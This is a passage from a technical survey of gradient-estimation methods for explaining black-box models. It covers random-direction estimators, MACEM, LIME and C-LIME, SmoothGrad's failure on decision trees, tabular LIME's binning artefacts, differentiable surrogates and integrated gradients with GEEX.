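A width of half a stair is enough to bring the estimates for both applicants within 2% of the long-run slope, whereas a forward quotient with h = 2.5 would give 0 for the first and 4 for the second.

Moving all features together can also reveal effects that single-feature steps miss. Suppose a model approves an applicant only if two features are both above 0, and the applicant has −0.5 on each. Changing either feature alone leaves the applicant rejected, so the one-feature difference quotients are 0 at any step size. Some random perturbations raise both features above 0, so averaging over the perturbations gives a nonzero slope. The smoothed function is Φ(x₁/σ)·Φ(x₂/σ), and with σ = 1 its slope for each feature is 0.352 × 0.309 ≈ 0.11.

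Independent perturbations provide this coverage but ignore correlations between features, so some queries describe applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment.

### One-point, forward and mirrored estimators

An estimate draws q random directions u, computes a contribution from each and averages them. There are three common contributions:

| Estimator | Contribution of one direction | Queries for q directions |
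| --- | --- | --- |
| One-point | f(x + σu)·u/σ | q |
| Forward two-point | [f(x + σu) − f(x)]·u/σ | q + 1 |
| Mirrored | [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)]·u/(2σ) | 2q |

*Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) shows that all three estimators equal the smoothed gradient in expectation. Subtracting f(x) doesn't change the expectation, because f(x) is a constant and E[u] = 0. The mirrored version has the same expectation because −u has the same distribution as u.

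The one-point estimator has a much higher variance than the two-point estimator. Each one-point contribution contains the term f(x)·u/σ, which averages to zero but is usually far larger than the slope. If the model outputs 0.9 and σ is 0.1, this term alone gives each feature a standard deviation of 9. After 1,000 directions, the error is still about 0.28 per feature. If the gradient has length 0.5, subtracting f(x) reduces the error to about 0.02 but requires one extra query. The one-point error also grows without limit as σ shrinks, and Zhou and colleagues prefer two-point estimators because of this unbounded variance. With the subtraction, the difference in outputs for a smooth model shrinks in proportion to σ, so dividing by σ does not make the error grow.

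The mirrored estimator also cancels the effect of curvature, which adds a term to the forward estimate that averages to zero but increases the variance. However, mirroring needs twice as many queries per direction. For a quadratic model with one feature, it is worth the extra queries if the slope changes by more than about 73% of its value over a distance σ. Otherwise, a forward estimate with twice as many directions is more accurate.

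At a jump, subtracting f(x) may help very little. For the single threshold at x = 0.5 with σ = 1, reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 316 queries with the one-point estimator, 292 with the forward one and 191 with the mirrored one. But the one-point figure changes if a constant is added to the output. If the model returned 80 and 90 instead of 0 and 1, the one-point estimator would need far more queries, while the other two would need the same number as before.

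### How the error grows with the number of features

A linear model shows how much error comes from the random directions themselves, because it has no truncation error and smoothing leaves its gradient g unchanged. The forward and mirrored contributions are then both equal to (g·u)u. To find their expected squared length, rotate the axes so that g points along the first one. Then

E[(g·u)²·‖u‖²] = ‖g‖²·E[u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)] = ‖g‖²·(3 + d − 1) = (d + 2)‖g‖².

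The 3 is the fourth moment of a standard normal number, and each of the other d − 1 terms has expectation 1. Subtracting the squared length of the mean, ‖g‖², gives the expected squared error from one direction. Averaging q directions divides it by q:

expected squared error = (d + 1)‖g‖²/q.

With 20 features, an error of 10% of the gradient's length requires 2,100 random directions, since 21/q must equal 0.01. Forward differences along the 20 coordinates recover the same gradient exactly from 21 queries. With only 20 random directions, the typical error is about as large as the gradient. For the 224 × 224 colour image, a 10% error would take about 15 million directions.

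Even features with no effect on the output get nonzero slope estimates. The estimate for feature i has variance (‖g‖² + gᵢ²)/q, so when gᵢ = 0 the spurious slope has a typical size of ‖g‖/√q. Suppose one of 20 features has slope 1 and the other 19 have slope 0. With 50 directions, the spurious slopes have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the largest is typically about 0.3. The important feature would still rank first, but a feature whose true slope was 0.1 would be indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones.

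Part of the problem is how the estimator uses the outputs. Each difference f(x + σu) − f(x) gives one linear equation for g. With d random directions, solving the d equations recovers a linear model's gradient exactly, whereas multiplying each difference by its direction and averaging leaves an error of about 100%. Perpendicular directions recover the gradient without solving equations, because the sum of (g·vⱼ)vⱼ is g when v₁, …, v_d are perpendicular and have length 1. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025) compares such structured directions with independent ones. It notes that structured directions should perform better but often need extra computation, which can make them impractical when d is very large.

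### Coordinate or random directions

In *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2018) describe the basic trade-off. A coordinate-difference estimate has lower variance than an estimate from one random direction, but takes about d times as many queries, where d is the number of input dimensions. The comparison is fairer when both methods get the same number of queries. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, Berahas and colleagues (2019) compared coordinate differences, linear interpolation, Gaussian smoothing and smoothing on a sphere. In both their theoretical bounds and their numerical tests, coordinate differences and interpolation generally needed fewer queries than smoothing for comparable accuracy. But they found that randomness helped in reinforcement learning,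 where a program learns from rewards.

In *Finite Difference Gradient Approximation* (2022), Katya Scheinberg argues that randomized schemes have no clear advantage inside an optimization method, and that theory and practice favour non-randomized schemes in general-purpose optimization. She leaves open whether randomized schemes are better in some particular setting. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with her general point. Their algorithm needs on the order of d/ϵ² queries with random directions and d/ϵ with coordinate directions to reach a target error ϵ on their constrained problems.

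Errors in a random gradient estimate generally matter less in optimization than in attribution. With one random direction u and a small learning rate α, a minimizer moves by −α(g·u)u, where g is the true gradient, and the output changes by about −α(g·u)². This quantity is never positive, so the step lowers the output or leaves it roughly unchanged, even though the gradient estimate is poor. Errors also average out over thousands of steps. An attribution has to give every feature a number, and no later steps correct it.

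Random directions are most useful when d + 1 queries are impractical. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, use them to estimate which training examples would improve a large language model. The gradient here is with respect to the model's billions of parameters, which are too many to perturb one at a time. Backpropagation can compute it, but for a model with 13 billion parameters this takes more than 12 times the memory of running the model forward. Their estimator needs K + 1 forward runs for K random directions, and the data it selected was about as useful as data chosen by competing methods. They use the estimates to find one overall direction and measure each example's effect along it with a finite difference, so they don't need an accurate value for each parameter.

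Random directions can also give a more accurate estimate when outputs are noisy and each feature may move only a short distance. For a linear model with 20 features, a gradient of length 1 and output noise of standard deviation 0.1, coordinate steps of 0.1 with 100 repeats at each of the 21 points give a typical error of 63% of the gradient's length. About the same number of queries, spread over 2,100 random directions with σ = 0.1, gives 17%, because every query provides information about every feature. However, the random perturbations are about 0.45 long. Coordinate steps of that length would reduce the error to 14%, if moving a single feature that far were acceptable.

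Coordinate differences are usually better for explaining a smooth model with a few dozen features. Random perturbations are easier to justify for a tree, where moving features together can change the prediction, or for an input with so many features that only a rough estimate is feasible.

### Contrastive explanations of trees and forests

Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, made early use of random directions to explain decision trees and random forests. Their method, MACEM, doesn't present the estimated gradient as the explanation. It uses the gradient to search for two altered versions of the input:

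- A pertinent negative is a nearby input that the model puts in a different class. For a rejected loan application, it might be the same application with more money in the checking account.
- A pertinent positive is a pared-down input that stays in the original class. It shows which parts of the application were enough for a rejection.

Both definitions need a baseline, which Dhurandhar and colleagues call the "base values". If the user doesn't supply them, the method uses the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. A pertinent positive may not move any feature further from its base value, and a pertinent negative may not move any feature closer. Suppose the median income is 50 thousand dollars and the applicant earns 42 thousand. The second rule limits the search to incomes of at most 42 thousand or at least 58 thousand, so it could never find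 that 45 thousand would have been enough.

For a pertinent negative, the search looks for the change δ that minimizes

c·max{S₀ − S₁, −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

where S₀ is the model's score for the original class at x + δ and S₁ is the highest score for any other class. The first term falls as another class catches up and overtakes, and stops falling once that class leads by κ. The other two terms keep the change small, and ‖δ‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes, favours leaving most features alone. An optional term rewards realistic inputs, but the experiments didn't use it. For a pertinent positive, the scores swap places and the penalties apply to the distance from the base values.

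The search works as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Estimate the gradient of the objective, without the ‖δ‖₁ term, from 50 random perturbations.
3. Move against the estimated gradient, shrink each feature's change toward zero, and project the result back into the allowed region.
4. Repeat for 100 steps, and keep the change with the smallest penalty among those that achieve the required class.

A search takes about 5,100 queries, including one at each step for the unperturbed point. A feature's importance in a pertinent negative is the size of its change, measured in standard deviations.

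### The extra division by μ

In step 2, MACEM draws its directions uniformly from the unit sphere instead of from a normal distribution. The length of each perturbation is then a fixed radius, μ. Dhurandhar and colleagues print the estimator as

(d/(qμ)) · Σⱼ [(f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x))/μ]·uⱼ,

which divides by μ twice. A linear model shows that this is a mistake. The quotient in square brackets is g·uⱼ. For a random unit vector, the average of (g·u)u is g/d, because the squared components of u add up to 1 and each has an average of 1/d. Multiplying by d gives g, so the second division turns the result into g/μ. With μ = 0.1, every slope would be ten times too large. The printed formula also contradicts the paper's own statement that the estimator is unbiased for the gradient of a smoothed function.

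The standard form divides once:

(d/q) · Σⱼ [(f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x))/μ]·uⱼ.

Zhou and colleagues give the same formula for a single direction. It estimates the gradient of f averaged over a ball of radius μ, and its squared error for a linear model is (d − 1)‖g‖²/q, slightly less than with normal directions.

The extra factor may be only a misprint. If the software did contain it, all the estimated slopes would be too large by the same factor, so their ranking would not change. The search would take longer steps but shrink each change by the same amount as before, so it would tend to alter more features. Tuning the parameters could compensate for this.

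A second problem is that the paper's error bound assumes the gradient of f changes gradually, but both models in the experiments, decision trees of depth at most 5 and forests of 100 trees, are piecewise constant. The search therefore gets useful information about the classes only if μ is large enough for some perturbations to cross a split.

### Categories as numbers

MACEM converts categories to numbers by frequency, from 0 for the most common to 1 for the rarest. If categories A, B and C occur 11, 6 and 1 times, they become 0, 0.5 and 1. The search can use any value between 0 and 1, and rounds to the nearest category before each query. This avoids adding a column for every category, but it makes the distance between two categories depend only on how often they occur. The search can't distinguish two equally common categories because they get the same number.

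Dhurandhar and colleagues also describe an alternative with a better theoretical basis, which smooths over categories much as f_σ smooths over numbers. It replaces a fixed category with a probability distribution over categories, samples from it, and averages the model's outputs. The derivative then measures how the average output changes as probability moves from one category to another. The sampling requires many more queries, so they used the frequency method in their experiments.

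### Results against LIME

Dhurandhar and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets, ranging from German Credit, with 20 features, to a dataset on the smell of molecules, with 4,869. They compared their method with LIME, which gives each feature a coefficient but doesn't produce altered inputs, so they constructed these inputs from LIME's coefficients. To obtain a pertinent negative, for example, they reset every feature with a positive coefficient to its base value.

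All of MACEM's altered inputs had the required class, compared with 33% to 96% of LIME's pertinent positives and 9% to 49% of its pertinent negatives. The comparison is weak because MACEM checks the class before it returns an answer and LIME was not designed for the task.

A more informative test compared each method's feature ranking with the model's behaviour when features were reset. MACEM's ranking had the higher correlation in 19 of 20 comparisons, though often by a small margin. On German Credit with a single tree, the correlations for pertinent positives were 0.68 for MACEM and 0.64 for LIME. Correlations were lower for most forests, falling to 0.20 for MACEM and −0.02 for LIME on a dataset of spinal conditions. A third test checked whether the methods picked the features used by an ideal altered input. MACEM again did better in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the test was biased towards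 it because its own answers served as the ideal whenever they were closer to the base values than the best training example.

Two experts, one in finance and one in neuroscience, also judged 50 randomly chosen explanations each without knowing which method had produced them. For the decision tree on the finance data, the expert found 41 of MACEM's pertinent positives reasonable and about 34 of LIME's. For pertinent negatives, the counts were 39 for MACEM and 15 for LIME. The neuroscientist found 43 of MACEM's pertinent positives reasonable and 34 of LIME's, and 40 of MACEM's pertinent negatives and 18 of LIME's. These ratings are better evidence that people find the explanations sensible than that they are faithful to the model, and they come from only one person in each field.

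None of the tests measured the accuracy of the estimated gradients, which was probably low. Even for a linear model, the typical error with 50 random directions would be 62% of the gradient's length for 20 features and nearly ten times its length for 4,869. MACEM can tolerate such errors because it takes 100 steps and checks the class of what it finds. On German Credit, coordinate differences would have taken 21 queries per step instead of 51, but Dhurandhar and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

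## Fitting a linear model around one input

The random-direction estimators multiply each change in output by its perturbation and average the products. Fitting a linear model to the same perturbed inputs and outputs usually gives a better gradient estimate. The coefficients of this local linear surrogate are the attributions.

### LIME

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it mainly for text and images. It works like this:

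1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels ("superpixels").
2. Make N altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. Removing a patch means painting it grey.
3. Query the model at every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight such as exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D is its distance from the original and ν is the kernel width.
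5. Choose the K most useful parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, with a 1 for each part that is present and a 0 for each part that is missing.
6. Report the coefficients.

A coefficient here estimates how much the output changes when a part of the input goes from absent to present, so it is closer to a forward marginal effect than to a slope. Deleting a word or greying out a patch replaces the finite-difference step.

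With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees, while one image explanation for a large network took about 10 minutes. They also explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. From these weights, a reader could spot a quirk of the dataset that was not visible from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were about atheism.

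The choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone does not come from any particular patch, so a set of patches cannot explain the label.

### C-LIME and its limit

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler version of LIME for numerical features, called Continuous LIME or C-LIME. C-LIME draws perturbed inputs a from a normal distribution with mean x and covariance matrix Σ, queries the model at each, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It uses no distance weights or lasso, because normal samples already cluster around x. The reference list of *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) includes an unrelated method for time-series health data with the same name.

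With unlimited samples, the fit chooses the intercept b and coefficients w that minimize

E[(f(a) − b − w·(a − x))²].

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)], because a − x has mean zero. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

E[(a − x)·f(a)] − b·E[a − x] − E[(a − x)(a − x)ᵀ]·w = 0.

The first term is cov(a, f(a)), the vector of covariances between each feature and the output. The second term is zero, and the matrix in the third is Σ. Therefore Σw = cov(a, f(a)), or

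w = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)).

If the features vary independently with standard deviation σ, then Σ = σ²I and a = x + σu, so the coefficient for feature i is cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ² = E[f(x + σu)·uᵢ]/σ. This is component i of the gradient of the smoothed function f_σ, so C-LIME and the random-direction estimators converge to the same attributions. The derivation does not require f to be differentiable, so it holds for trees as well as networks.

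The formula also holds for correlated perturbations, where w is the gradient of f averaged over the correlated neighbourhood. Correlating the perturbations can reduce, but not eliminate, impossible queries. If Σ makes age and years of employment rise and fall together, fewer perturbed applicants are 25-year-olds with 30 years of experience.

### What the fit gains from each query

With one feature and two samples, the fitted slope is [f(a₁) − f(a₂)]/(a₁ − a₂), a difference quotient with a random step. More generally, if f(a) = b + w·a exactly, each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns b, w₁, …, w_d. The equations have a single solution when the d + 1 points are in general position, meaning that no flat surface of dimension d − 1 contains them all. With two features, the three points must not lie on one line. Points drawn from a normal distribution meet this condition with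 probability 1.

21 queries are enough to fit a linear model with 20 features. Averaging random directions does much worse because it ignores chance correlations between the directions, which least squares corrects for.

Exact recovery with so few points requires exact outputs. If each output has independent error with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the fitted gradient of a linear model is

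d·s²/(σ²·(n − d − 2))

for n samples. This is valid only when n exceeds d + 2. With fewer samples the expectation is infinite, because the points sometimes fall very close to a flat surface. In the earlier noisy example, with 20 features, s = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and about 2,100 queries, averaging random directions gave an error of 17%. Least squares gives 10%.

The linear fit also needs fewer queries when the model's output has a jump. For a threshold at 0 and an input at 0.5 with σ = 1, it reaches a standard error of 10% with about 76 queries, compared with 191 for the mirrored estimator.

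### SmoothGrad and the equivalence theorem

SmoothGrad averages the model's true gradient over random perturbations:

(1/n) · Σⱼ ∇f(x + σuⱼ).

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SmoothGrad* to clean up heat maps for image classifiers. They suspected that raw gradients look speckled because the slope of a ReLU network fluctuates over tiny distances. When they gradually changed an image, by too little in total for a person to notice, the partial derivatives for one pixel varied widely. Their averaged maps looked best with σ at 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and improved little beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because there was no correct answer to compare them with. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining speckle to samples with pixel values outside the valid range.

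SmoothGrad needs the model's internals and C-LIME needs only its outputs. Nevertheless, Agarwal and colleagues state that for any function f and any invertible Σ the two have the same limit, Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)). Their proof for SmoothGrad relies on Stein's lemma, which equates cov(a, f(a)) with Σ·E[∇f(a)]. With one feature, the lemma is integration by parts. Let p be the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then

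E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(z)·p(z − x) dz = −∫ f(z)·p′(z − x) dz = ∫ f(z)·(z − x)/σ²·p(z − x) dz,

and the last integral is cov(a, f(a))/σ².

They tested the agreement on three datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Network accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, two clusters | 1,000 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 10,503 | 15 | 96.3% |
| Online shopping sessions | 12,330 | 11 | 99.8% |

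Each model was a small neural network with 10 units per hidden layer and ELU activations, which are similar to ReLUs but smooth. For every test input, Agarwal and colleagues computed both explanations with σ² = 1 and summed the absolute differences between the attributions. The average difference shrank as they used more perturbations, and the two methods essentially agreed at about 100 perturbations, far fewer than the theoretical bounds required. On the bankruptcy data, the methods converged faster when σ² was 0.1 or 0.01, and more slowly for a less accurate network.

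These results support the theorem for small, smooth models with no jumps and at most 15 features. The features in the two real datasets were measured in standard deviations, so σ² = 1 is a very wide neighbourhood. With 15 features, a typical perturbed company lies almost four standard deviations from the original.

### Where the theorem fails

The version of Stein's lemma in the proof requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have finite expected size. A threshold function, which outputs 1 when x > 0 and 0 otherwise, meets both conditions. Its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, and a random sample lands on the jump with probability zero. SmoothGrad therefore returns 0 for any number of samples, but C-LIME converges to 0.35 at x = 0.5 with σ = 1.

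Integration by parts breaks down at a jump. Suppose f has jumps of height J₁, J₂, … at t₁, t₂, … and is smooth in between. Applying the rule to each smooth piece and adding up leaves an extra term for every jump:

cov(a, f(a))/σ² = E[f′(a)] + Σₖ Jₖ·p(tₖ − x).

SmoothGrad estimates the first term on the right, and C-LIME estimates both. In a decision tree the first term is zero, so SmoothGrad returns zero and C-LIME's estimate comes entirely from the second term. SmoothGrad's omission is harder to notice in a model that combines a smooth score with a hard rule, because the estimate can look plausible while leaving out the rule. For example, if f(x) = 0.1x plus a bonus of 1 when x > 0, then at x = 0.5 with σ = 1 SmoothGrad returns 0.10 and C-LIME returns 0.45.

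The lemma requires that integrating the derivative recovers the function. This holds if f is locally Lipschitz and doesn't grow too fast far from x. Locally Lipschitz means that near any point, the output changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. ReLU networks meet these conditions, because a kink changes the slope without making the output jump. Continuity alone isn't enough, since the Cantor function climbs continuously from 0 to 1 even though its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

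The same problem arises in robotics. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) compare two ways to improve a robot's controller in a physics simulator. One averages the simulator's exact gradients over random perturbations, as SmoothGrad does, and the other uses only the simulated outcomes. They prove that the outcome-based estimate is unbiased even if the physics or the cost function jumps, as when a small change in a throw decides whether a ball hits a wall or clears it. Their proof for averaged gradients requires locally Lipschitz physics and a continuously differentiable cost. Their counterexample is the same threshold function. They note that every sampled gradient there is exactly 0, so the sample variance is also 0 and the estimate appears perfectly precise even though it is wrong.

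Many simulators replace each jump with a steep ramp. This satisfies the theorem, but the average gradient over a finite sample can still be far from the true value, an effect that Suh and colleagues call "empirical bias". *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), which approaches a jump as T shrinks. With T = 0.001, x = 0.5 and σ = 1, the gradient averages 0.35, but nearly all of that comes from samples within 0.01 of the threshold. About 70% of batches of 50 samples contain no such sample, so their average gradients are below 0.05. A least-squares fit to 50 outputs would give 0.35 with a typical error of about 0.04.

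Onoda and colleagues got strong results on standard robot-control tasks by weighting the two estimates according to their variance, without testing for jumps. They concluded that empirical bias mattered little on those tasks, but this does not show that it matters little for trees, whose output changes only in jumps.

A second theorem in Agarwal and colleagues' paper also fails. According to that theorem, moving the input by a small distance changes either explanation by at most G/(2σ) times that distance, where G is the largest gradient of f. For the threshold function G is 0, so the explanation would have to be the same everywhere, but with σ = 1, C-LIME's slope falls from 0.40 at x = 0 to 0.05 at x = 2. A different bound does hold for C-LIME if the output always lies between 0 and 1. Differentiating the smoothed function twice shows that the limiting explanation then changes by at most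 0.48/σ² times the distance. C-LIME is therefore stable on trees too, provided σ isn't small.

### Width as a step size

The width σ plays the same role in a local fit as the step size h in a difference quotient. Output noise adds an error proportional to 1/σ, and the curvature of a smooth function adds a bias proportional to σ². For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, the true slope is 0, a central quotient gives h², and the fit converges to 3σ². In one dimension, a fit of width σ therefore has about the same truncation error as a central quotient with h = √3·σ.

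With many features the bias can be much larger, because the fit perturbs them all at once. Let f(x) = x₁·(x₂² + … + x_d²), and suppose the input to explain is the origin. Moving x₁ alone never changes the output, so the difference quotient for x₁ is 0 at any step size. The fitted coefficient of x₁ converges to (d − 1)σ², which is 4.75 for 20 features and σ = 0.5. This value is correct if the goal is the slope of the smoothed function, but it is a poor estimate of the gradient at x.

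Distance weights are another way to set the width. If the samples have standard deviation τ and the weights are exp(−D²/(2ν²)), the weighted fit converges to the same coefficients as an unweighted fit with

σ² = τ²ν²/(τ² + ν²).

For τ = 1 and ν = 0.5, this gives σ = 0.45. But weighting wastes queries. With 20 features, the average weight is about one ten-millionth, so only the few nearest of 5,000 samples would have any influence, too few to determine 21 unknowns. Sampling directly from the narrower distribution avoids this.

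### Standard LIME on tables of numbers

The standard LIME software does something quite different with tabular data. By default it cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set, then explains the prediction in terms of bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse this default procedure:

1. For each sample and each feature, pick one of the p = 4 bins at random, with equal probability.
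2. Draw a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution.
3. Record a 1 if the bin is the one that contains x, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Weight the sample by exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features that landed in a different bin from x.
5. Regress the outputs on the zeros and ones.

The samples cover the whole range of the data, so only the weights could make the explanation local. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the weights as a counterbalance to this global sampling. However, the default kernel width is ν = √(0.75d), so even a sample that shares no bins with x has a weight of exp(−2/3) ≈ 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that shares all of them.

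Garreau and von Luxburg derive the coefficients in the limit of many samples. For a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, their formula reduces to

coefficient = average effect in the bin that contains x − average effect in the other bins,

whatever the value of ν. This is a difference between group averages, and its sign needn't match the slope's.

The credit score gains 10 points with every 5 thousand dollars of income. If incomes in the training set run evenly from 0 to 100 thousand, the average scores in the four bins are 20, 70, 120 and 170. An applicant who earns 42 thousand is in the second bin, so the coefficient is 70 − (20 + 120 + 170)/3 ≈ −33. The negative sign is correct in that people in that income range score lower on average than people elsewhere, but anyone who reads the coefficient as a slope would conclude that a higher income lowers the score. Every applicant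 between 25 and 50 thousand gets the same −33, and at 51 thousand it becomes +33. With five bins, the applicant at 42 thousand is in the middle bin, where the average score is 95. The other four bins also average 95, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg ran the same kind of test on a linear model with ten features, and changing from four bins to five erased almost the entire explanation.

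In a simplified version of LIME that measures true distances, the kernel width ν can also make a relevant feature's coefficient vanish. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) used the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight irrelevant features. At ν = 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep, and at ν = 0.53 the second coefficient vanished. The kernel width also affects default LIME. When it was used to explain a kernel regressor trained on wine-quality data, one coefficient changed sign as ν varied.

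*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows another artefact, using a tree with two features that predicts high values inside one small rectangle and is nearly flat elsewhere. An input far from the rectangle can still get a large coefficient for the first feature if its value for that feature falls in the same bin as the rectangle. LIME weights each sample by how many of its bins differ from the input's and ignores distance, so the rectangle influences the explanation even though the prediction barely changes near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg add that such alignments are rarer with many features.

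The analysis also showed that features the model does not use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that the explanation of a forest is the average of the explanations of its trees. Users who want a slope can switch off binning, which brings LIME much closer to C-LIME.

### Neighbourhoods and losses

LIME, C-LIME and SmoothGrad all approximate f near x with a simpler function. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods do this: these three, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, and Occlusion, which removes parts of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood where they approximate the model and in the loss (the measure of error) they minimize.

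C-LIME and SmoothGrad can use the same normal neighbourhood, but they minimize different losses. C-LIME minimizes the squared error in the outputs, E[(f(a) − b − w·(a − x))²]. SmoothGrad computes the average gradient, which is the w that minimizes the squared error in the slopes, E[‖∇f(a) − w‖²]. For a smooth model, both losses give the same w. For a tree, every slope in the second loss is zero, so w = 0 reduces that loss to zero.

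Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method can give the best approximation in every neighbourhood. For the threshold function at x = 0.5, the best line is practically flat with σ = 0.1 but has a slope of 0.48 with σ = 0.5, and each line fits poorly in the other's neighbourhood. Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method by how faithfully it approximates the model, so the user first has to decide which changes to the input matter.

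Even the best line may fit badly. With σ = 0.5 in this example, it accounts for 44% of the variance in the output. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can report such a measure of fit without querying the model again. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that if a user knows nothing about how simple or robust the model is, common local explanations reveal nothing about it beyond the prediction itself. A slope is informative only when combined with an assumption that limits how the model can behave nearby.

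### Differentiable surrogates

A linear surrogate describes one neighbourhood. A user who needs many explanations can instead train a smooth imitation of the whole model once, and then differentiate the imitation wherever a slope is needed. Baehrens and colleagues did this with a Parzen-window estimate. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, use neural networks:

1. Label the dataset with the black-box classifier.
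2. Train one network, the surrogate, to predict those labels.
3. Train a second network to output, for any input, the smallest change that flips the surrogate's decision. The training uses the surrogate's gradients, so the original model can be a forest or a remote service.

The predicted change is the explanation. On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, the reverse of this change pointed in nearly the same direction as LIME's coefficients for the vast majority of points. After training, an explanation needs no further queries, whereas LIME typically needs thousands.

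A surrogate can match the model's outputs closely and still have the wrong slopes. If s(x) = f(x) + 0.01·sin(1000x), the two functions never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by up to 10. If the surrogate is trained only on labels, its slopes can also depend on when training stops. For example, when the classifier is a single threshold and the surrogate is a sigmoid centred on it, the usual training loss keeps falling as the sigmoid gets steeper. The size of the attributions then means little, though their order may be unaffected.

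One can soften a tree without any training if its splits are accessible, by replacing each yes-or-no test xᵢ > t with a sigmoid of (xᵢ − t)/T. An input then goes partly down both branches, and the output becomes a differentiable weighted average of the leaf values. The temperature T acts as another step size. For the single threshold, the softened slope at x = 0.5 is 0.24 at T = 1, 0.39 at T = 0.5 and 0.07 at T = 0.1.

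Using normal distributions instead of sigmoids gives the smoothed function itself. Each leaf of an ordinary tree is a box that covers feature i from some lower limit lᵢ to some upper limit rᵢ. The probability that a perturbed input lands in the box is the product over all features of

Φ((rᵢ − xᵢ)/σ) − Φ((lᵢ − xᵢ)/σ).

The sum of each leaf's value times its probability is exactly f_σ(x), and differentiating this sum gives the limit of C-LIME with no sampling error. For a forest, one averages the results over the trees. For boosted trees, one adds them, and the result applies to the raw score before any conversion to a probability. A forest of 500 trees with 32 leaves each requires 16,000 such products, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. A user with only query access can't see the boxes and has to sample instead.

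## Attribution for images and text by integrating estimated gradients

An accurate gradient can still give almost no attribution to the feature that decided a prediction. Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its output is the sigmoid f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which levels off near 0 and 1. At x = 6 the output is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025, so x gets almost no attribution even though the output depends only on x. The attribution shrinks further as the model becomes more confident. Gradient-times-input hardly helps, since 6 × 0.0025 is only 0.015. Cai and Wunder use a sigmoid to show that this problem, called saturation, affects estimated gradients as well as exact ones.

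Comparing the input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, shows the effect of x. For images, the baseline is often a black image or a blurred copy. If the baseline is x = −3, where the output is 0.05, moving from the baseline to the input raises the output by 0.95.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method adds up slopes along the straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x. A point on the path is x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1, and the attribution of feature i is

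(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x(α)) dα.

By the chain rule, the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ over all features is the rate at which the output changes with α. The attributions therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the sigmoid example, the single feature gets the full 0.95. Because each slope is multiplied by a difference in its feature, the attributions also don't depend on the feature's units or zero point, as long as the baseline uses the same scale.

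In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points ending at the input give 0.90 for the sigmoid. On a decision tree, integrated gradients returns zero for every feature, so completeness fails.

### GEEX

Cai and Wunder's method, GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), replaces each gradient on the path with an estimate from random perturbations. Their preprint gives the path as x′ − α(x − x′), which appears to be a sign error. At α = 1 this gives 2x′ − x, so with a black baseline the path would end at an image with negative pixel values. With a plus sign, the path ends at the input, as their proof of completeness requires.

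The obvious way to combine the two steps is to take n perturbations at each of s points, but then the user has to decide how to divide the queries between n and s. GEEX merges them:

1. Draw a random position α between 0 and 1 and a random perturbation σu.
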